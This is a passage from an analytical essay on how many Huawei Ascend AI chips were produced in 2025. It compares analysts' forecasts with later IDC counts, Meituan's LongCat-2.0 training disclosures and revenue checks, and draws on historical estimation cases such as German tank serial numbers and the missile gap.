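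Meituan didn't name the chip. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports only that it was a domestic design. The best clue is the chip's memory, which Meituan said was less than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. TechRadar reports that this limited memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham concludes that the chip can't be the 910C (128 gigabytes) or from the 950 series (at least 112), which leaves the 910B (64) or a similar chip from another company.

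But a 910C has two dies, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, so it would also fit if Meituan counted each die as a chip. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that Chinese media and online commentators had concluded that Meituan used the 910C. According to i-SCOOP, Meituan grouped its machines into superpods of up to 48. If each machine holds eight chips, a full superpod has 384, the same number as a CloudMatrix, which uses 910Cs. Tabbit also reports that Meituan acknowledged HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips.

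Huawei was therefore very probably the supplier, and the 910C is at least as likely as the 910B. Which chip it was hardly affects the calculation, because one 910C die is only slightly faster than a 910B. But each 910C uses two dies, so 50,000 dies would make only 25,000 finished chips.

Meituan also left out the exact duration, the utilization and how often the machines failed. It reported no rollbacks (returns to an earlier saved version after something goes wrong) and no unrecoverable jumps in the model's error rate. According to Tabbit's summary, failures fell by more than 70%, but without a starting rate, that could mean a drop from ten a day to fewer than three or from a hundred to fewer than thirty.

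These omissions stand out because Meituan had been more open about an earlier model. In its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the company disclosed that training finished within 30 days and that the system was available 98.48% of the time. Meituan may have left out the new figures because they were less impressive, or to protect its supplier. If the job took two million chip-days on 910Bs, the chips averaged about 18% of their peak speed over the whole run, including lost time.

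Anyone can download LongCat-2.0 and test it. Cunningham reports that it scores well below the leading models on outside benchmarks, near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But no one can tell from the finished model which chips Meituan trained it on, so that part of the claim still depends on the company's word.

### How often developers name their chips

Many developers, like Meituan, don't name their hardware supplier. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They used software to search each model's description, code and research paper for signs of the hardware used to train it. The search found no usable sign for more than 40% of the models. Nvidia appeared for 1,581 of 3,876 models, more than any other supplier.

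Ríos and colleagues found only one well-known developer, China's Zhipu AI, that had documented training on Ascend chips. They noted that DeepSeek had not disclosed any such training in its model descriptions or technical reports, despite many press accounts of it.

The survey probably misses some use of Ascends. Ríos and colleagues acknowledge that certain details appear only in Chinese-language announcements, and developers may avoid naming Huawei for fear of US sanctions. The survey could also overcount Nvidia hardware, because it treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's software, as strong evidence that a developer used Nvidia chips. A developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. The survey took place in May 2026, before LongCat-2.0 came out.

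Similarly, an earlier count by Blablová and Rahman found that developers had used Western hardware for more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Some developers bought their chips before the export controls, when they had little reason to choose Huawei, so the count is better evidence of which chips they used than of how well Huawei's Ascend chips could perform.

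## How earlier estimates compared with later evidence

The many public forecasts of Huawei's chip output for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 1 million. Other analysts have since tried to count how many chips the company made.

### The forecasts for 2025

In February 2025 the Financial Times' sources said Huawei planned to make 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs that year, according to DigiTimes. In May, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities forecast shipments of 700,000 chips from the 910 series, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Different yield estimates don't explain the gap, because the Financial Times reported the lower output but put the 910C's yield at nearly 40%, while Rakesh put it at about 30%.

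Nvidia gave the highest estimate. In a report to the US government, which The Wire China reviewed, it estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025. At the time, Nvidia was asking for permission to sell more of its own chips in China. It did no new modelling for the report and relied on outside groups, including SemiAnalysis, CSIS, Bernstein and Morgan Stanley.

CFR mistakenly cited SemiAnalysis as expecting 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That is roughly what Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. Their estimate for 2025 was 805,000.

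| Date | Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Financial Times' sources | 400,000 | Planned production, three-quarters of it 910Bs |
| May 2025 | Mizuho | 700,000 | Shipments of all 910-series chips |
| By June 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Over 800,000 | Deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs |
| June 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 | "Production capacity" for Ascend chips |
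| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Shipments, 653,000 of them 910Cs |
| 2025 | Nvidia | 1 million | Sales of AI chips |
| December 2025 | SemiAnalysis, as CFR cited it | 200,000–300,000 | Finished chips, but really for 2026 |
| December 2025 | Sources CFR cited | 300,000–400,000 | AI chips produced |
| December 2025 | CFR, median case | 400,000 | 910Cs only |
| December 2025 | CFR, high case | 800,000 | 910Cs only |
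| **Later counts** | | | |
| April 2026 | IDC | About 812,000 | AI chips shipped |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | About 800,000 | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |

If IDC's count is correct, the Wall Street Journal and SemiAnalysis estimates were almost exactly right, Nvidia's was 23% too high, and Kessler's ceiling was about a quarter of the true number. The Commerce Department and Nvidia both had a direct stake in export policy, and both erred in the direction that helped them. But the estimate from the Financial Times' sources was also far too low, and they had no obvious political motive. They may have known about only part of Huawei's production. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the newspaper's figure of 200,000 910Bs for 2024 was also about half of other analysts' estimates.

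The two later counts aren't independent checks, because Epoch AI relied mainly on SemiAnalysis, and IDC may have talked to some of the same suppliers. The close match between 800,000 and 812,000 also suggests more precision than Epoch AI claims, since most of the ranges for individual chips in its *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two.

The forecast that CFR misdated has also done poorly for 2026, the year it actually covered. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026 alone, about twice what Patel and colleagues expected for the full year. They had assumed that Huawei would get no more smuggled memory, and they had dismissed the slower memory that Huawei probably uses in the 950PR.

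### What IDC counted

IDC's figure for Huawei comes from a report, reviewed by Reuters, on China's whole market for AI accelerator cards. Of the roughly 4 million cards it covers, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, AMD 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (2026).

Outsiders can check one of these entries against company accounts. IDC credited Cambricon with about 116,000 cards, and Cambricon reported selling 117,436 units. The figures are close, but IDC may have asked Cambricon or used its published sales. Outsiders can't do the same check with Huawei's accounts.

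IDC's Nvidia figure is harder to explain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that China bought about 1.5 million H20s between early 2024 and April 2025, when Washington restricted the chip. IDC counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025 alone. At the $11,400 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales in spring 2025 would be only about 400,000 chips. IDC must have included a lot of other hardware, perhaps weaker Nvidia cards or chips that reached China through intermediaries. If it counted Huawei's cards as broadly, the 812,000 could include small cards such as the Atlas 300I Duo, and the number of 910Bs and 910Cs would be lower.

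IDC's rules could also make it miss some cards. Its worldwide server statistics count a server as "accelerated" only if it is sold with the accelerator installed (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record*), so they leave out cards that a customer buys separately and installs. IDC may not have used this rule for its China figure, which counts cards rather than servers.

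Even if all 812,000 were 910-series chips, their total computing power could equal anywhere from about 263,000 H100s, if they were all 910Bs, to about 657,000, if they were all 910Cs. The Reuters account of IDC's report doesn't break them down by model. Shipments in 2025 can also include chips that Huawei finished in 2024 and chips with dies that TSMC made even earlier.

### Was Kessler wrong?

If Kessler meant all the Ascends Huawei could finish in 2025, he was almost certainly wrong, but he may have meant only chips made in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick in August that the Commerce Department projected Huawei could "indigenously manufacture only up to 200,000" Ascends. Epoch AI also suggests that the figure may cover only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. However, "indigenously" was the committee's word, and Kessler didn't use it in his reported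 answer.

This narrower reading is possible because Huawei had so many dies from TSMC. The table uses SemiAnalysis' shipment figures and an 80% packaging yield to estimate how many dies Huawei needed.

| Year | 910Bs shipped | 910Cs shipped | Dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 457,000 | 50,000 | 696,000 |
| 2025 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 1,823,000 |
| Both years | 609,000 | 703,000 | 2,519,000 |

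If all 2.9 million TSMC dies worked, Huawei could have built every Ascend it shipped in both years without any dies from SMIC, and had about 380,000 left. If it had only 2 million, close to the figure that US officials gave CSIS, SMIC had to supply the other 519,000, enough for about 208,000 finished 910Cs over the two years. The close match with 200,000 is partly luck, but the calculation shows that a low figure for Chinese production can be consistent with 812,000 shipments.

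Patel and colleagues would reject this defence. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" because SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies a year with a small share of its advanced capacity. They estimated that with enough memory, Huawei could have finished 1.175 million chips in 2025. If Kessler used "production capacity" to mean the capacity to make compute dies, his figure therefore looks worse.

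The estimate of "at or below 200,000" is easiest to defend if it counted only chips made entirely in China, including the memory. China produced hardly any high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, so the true number of such chips was probably close to zero, which would make the estimate correct but almost useless. It would still have given the wrong impression to a senator or congressman who wanted to know how much computing power China was gaining.

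The Commerce Department could settle what Kessler meant if it published its definition and calculations. Outsiders would need SMIC's production records or a larger set of teardowns to find out whether the narrower claim was true. If 200,000 of the 812,000 chips had SMIC dies, there would be a 24% chance of finding none in five randomly chosen chips, so a few teardowns can't rule out that number. With 11 chips, the chance falls below 5%.

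### Checking the total against revenue

Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI chips provides another test. Reuters relayed an unverified figure of $7.5 billion. Divided by IDC's figure of 812,000 chips, that gives an average of about $9,200 per chip.

That is lower than any of the reported prices for the 910C. Reuters reported that a 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan (roughly $13,000) at the start of 2026. In 2024 Huawei discussed orders for more than 70,000 910Cs worth around $2 billion, or about $28,600 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei already has a new chip to rival Nvidia's AI GPUs*. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* gives a price of $8.2 million for a CloudMatrix 384, or about $21,400 per chip, though this also covers the servers and networking.

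| Assumed revenue per chip | Basis | Chips sold for $7.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $9,200 | IDC's count | 812,000 |
| $13,000 | 910C board, early 2026 | 577,000 |
| $21,400 | Share of a complete CloudMatrix | 351,000 |
| $28,600 | Order talks in 2024 | 262,000 |

At any of these prices, $7.5 billion in revenue implies sales of more than 200,000 chips. To earn that much from 200,000 chips, Huawei would have had to charge an average of $37,500 each, about what it was quoting in September 2026 for the much newer 950DT. The revenue figure is therefore evidence against the broad reading of Kessler's claim, but it can't test the narrow one, because Huawei's revenue doesn't depend on who made the dies.

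At $13,000 each, the 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimated would have brought in about $8.5 billion, more than Huawei's entire reported AI chip revenue, before counting any 910Bs. Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 chips of each model fits better because it leaves about $8,400 for each 910B. Huawei may have shipped fewer 910Cs than SemiAnalysis thought, but large customers probably paid less than $13,000, and chips that Huawei installed in its own cloud may not have counted as sales. The revenue check is therefore good enough to reject a total of 200,000, but too rough to choose between 600,000 and 800,000.

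### The gap with Nvidia

CFR's median case for 2025 was about half of IDC's count, but its conclusion that Huawei was far behind Nvidia held up. Even its high case of 800,000 910Cs came to about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2025 output.

CFR's high case of 800,000 910Cs was close to IDC's total in number of chips but probably somewhat too high in computing power, because some of the chips Huawei shipped were less powerful 910Bs. CFR's figure would be about 647,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 530,000, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000.

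CFR assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025, 80% of them Blackwells. Counting each Blackwell as a B200, that is about 9.1 million H100-equivalents in 8-bit format. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is 6% of this total. If all 812,000 chips in IDC's figure were 910Cs, the share would be 7%. On the same assumption, Nvidia's figure of 1 million Huawei chips gives 9%. A policymaker who used the highest forecast available in 2025 would still have concluded that Nvidia produced about 11 times as much computing power as Huawei.

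This comparison covers only two companies, and China also uses many foreign chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, counting both chips in China and those the companies rent abroad. A colleague made an independent estimate based on the computing needed to train and run China's AI models and got nearly the same number. The agreement gives some support to the national total but is weak evidence about Huawei. If Huawei had shipped only 200,000 910Cs in 2025, the total would fall by about 370,000 H100-equivalents and still be well within ChinaTalk's range.

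### German tanks

Analysts can rarely check their estimates against a rival's own records. They could after the Second World War, when the Allies captured German production figures for tanks and other weapons. From early 1943, a team at the US embassy in London had estimated German output from the serial numbers and other markings on captured equipment. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie described how these estimates compared with the German figures in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947).

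Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the Allies capture a random sample of *k* tanks, of which the highest serial number is *m*. A good estimate of the total is

*total = m + m/k − 1*

For example, if the captured tanks have the numbers 14, 37, 52, 88 and 90, the estimate is 90 + 18 − 1 = 107. The highest number seen is usually a little below the true total, so the formula adds the average gap between the observed numbers. Here, 85 numbers below 90 are missing, spread over five gaps, so the average gap is 17.

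The method worked much better than conventional intelligence, as these figures for monthly tank production show.

| Month | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

Conventional estimates of German tank production were four to eight times the true figures. Estimates from serial numbers were 39% too high for June 1940, but within 10% for the other two months. The real calculations were more complicated than the formula, because German factories used several numbering systems. In one case, the team examined the road wheels of two Panther tanks and worked out how many moulds the manufacturers were using. From this they estimated that Germany had made 270 Panthers in February 1944, compared with 276 in the records.

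Serial numbers were good evidence because German factories needed them for their own purposes, not to impress or deceive the Allies. A similar method could quickly distinguish between the main estimates for Huawei. If Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and numbered them in order, a randomly chosen chip would have a 75% chance of being numbered above 200,000. A sample of three would have a 98% chance of including at least one such chip, which would be enough to show that the total was higher than Kessler's ceiling.

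Huawei can easily prevent outsiders from estimating production from serial numbers. It can give chips random codes and keep the key in a database, which was much less practical for a tank factory in 1942. Outsiders also get very few Ascends, often from the same seller, while the Allies collected equipment from many battlefields. Date codes on memory and other parts are more promising, because Huawei doesn't control how its suppliers mark them. They can show when a chip's parts were made, but not how many chips there are.

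### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, two months later. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was capable of having 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. This was an estimate of what Soviet industry could do if the country's leaders chose to, much like the later estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs.

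Several groups with different aims benefited from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, usually gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Anyone who took Soviet boasts and Air Force warnings as independent confirmation of each other would have been badly misled.

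American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding large numbers of missiles, but they had covered too little of the country to rule them out. The first film from America's Corona satellites, recovered in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. An estimate of June 1961 still put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 50 to 100. By September, more photographs and other intelligence had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was above the true number of about four.

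Satellites could settle the question because the first Soviet ICBM was enormous and needed a large launch site with a railway. Analysts didn't have to see the whole country to reject the highest estimates. If there had been 20 sites and the photographs had covered a random half of the possible locations, the chance of missing every site would have been about one in a million. With four sites, it would have been one in 16. Analysts could therefore use the same photographs to rule out a large force much more reliably than to count a small one.

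AI chips don't have such a visible sign, and a truck can carry thousands of them. Satellite images of data centres could show that China lacks the sites to run several million Ascends in large clusters, but they couldn't distinguish 600,000 chips from 800,000 if the chips were spread over many ordinary buildings.

### Soviet computers

The CIA and other US agencies also spent decades estimating how far Soviet computing lagged behind. Their estimates could never be checked as clearly as those compared with the German tank records, partly because the agencies often expressed the lag in years. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy the System/360 computers, which IBM had begun to deliver in 1965. The first Soviet copies appeared in the early 1970s, so the lag was about seven years by date of design. That figure doesn't measure how many of the copies worked reliably, or how many Soviet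 factories and laboratories had one.

*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a 1985 US government report, said that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. A shrinking lead supported the report's case for stricter export controls, but much of the evidence was solid. In 1981 and 1982, a KGB officer named Vladimir Vetrov gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on Soviet efforts to obtain Western technology. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the case, later wrote in the CIA's journal that the documents showed that Soviet research relied heavily on the West's.

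Before Vetrov's disclosures, an American analyst who examined a good Soviet computer could easily have given Soviet industry too much credit for it. Someone who measured the speed of a 910C in 2025 without opening it might have taken it as proof of what SMIC could make. Foreign technology can still do useful work, so it belongs in an estimate of a rival's present strength, but it is a poor guide to what the rival can produce once the supply stops.

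The Soviet comparison has limits. Soviet computer makers had little competition and few demanding customers, whereas Huawei has to sell to companies such as ByteDance that know Nvidia's chips well. Those customers test the chips and sometimes talk about the results. China also sells electronics worldwide, so outsiders can buy and examine far more of its products than they could of the Soviet Union's.

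### China's undisclosed supercomputers

In these three cases, outsiders mostly feared that a rival was stronger than it was. They can also underestimate a rival that stops publishing. The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their results on a standard test, which owners submit voluntarily. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 until 2018, but China then stopped submitting its best new systems.

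In October 2021 the technology website The Next Platform reported that China already had two exascale computers, which can perform at least a billion billion floating-point operations per second. Neither was on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The first exascale machine officially ranked there was America's Frontier, in May 2022, so anyone relying on the list would have thought the United States got there first. Many specialists suspect that China kept quiet to avoid more US sanctions, since Washington had put several Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List.

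Chinese scientists still wanted credit for their work, and in 2021 a team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway machine. They reported using about 42 million processor cores and reaching 1.2 EFLOPS with 32-bit numbers. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, so the result didn't show where the machine would have ranked, but it left little doubt that China had built a very large supercomputer.

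Research papers and company announcements can also reveal large groups of Ascends. Huawei reported more than 238,000 cards in Guizhou, Meituan trained a model on 50,000 chips that very probably came from Huawei, and DeepSeek's founder reportedly spoke of 16,000. These total about 304,000 chips, assuming none appear twice and Meituan didn't count each die as a chip. That is less than a quarter of the 1.3 million Ascends that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Chinese supercomputing centres build a few enormous machines, each of which can produce a famous paper, but most Ascends go to customers who have no reason to publish anything about them.
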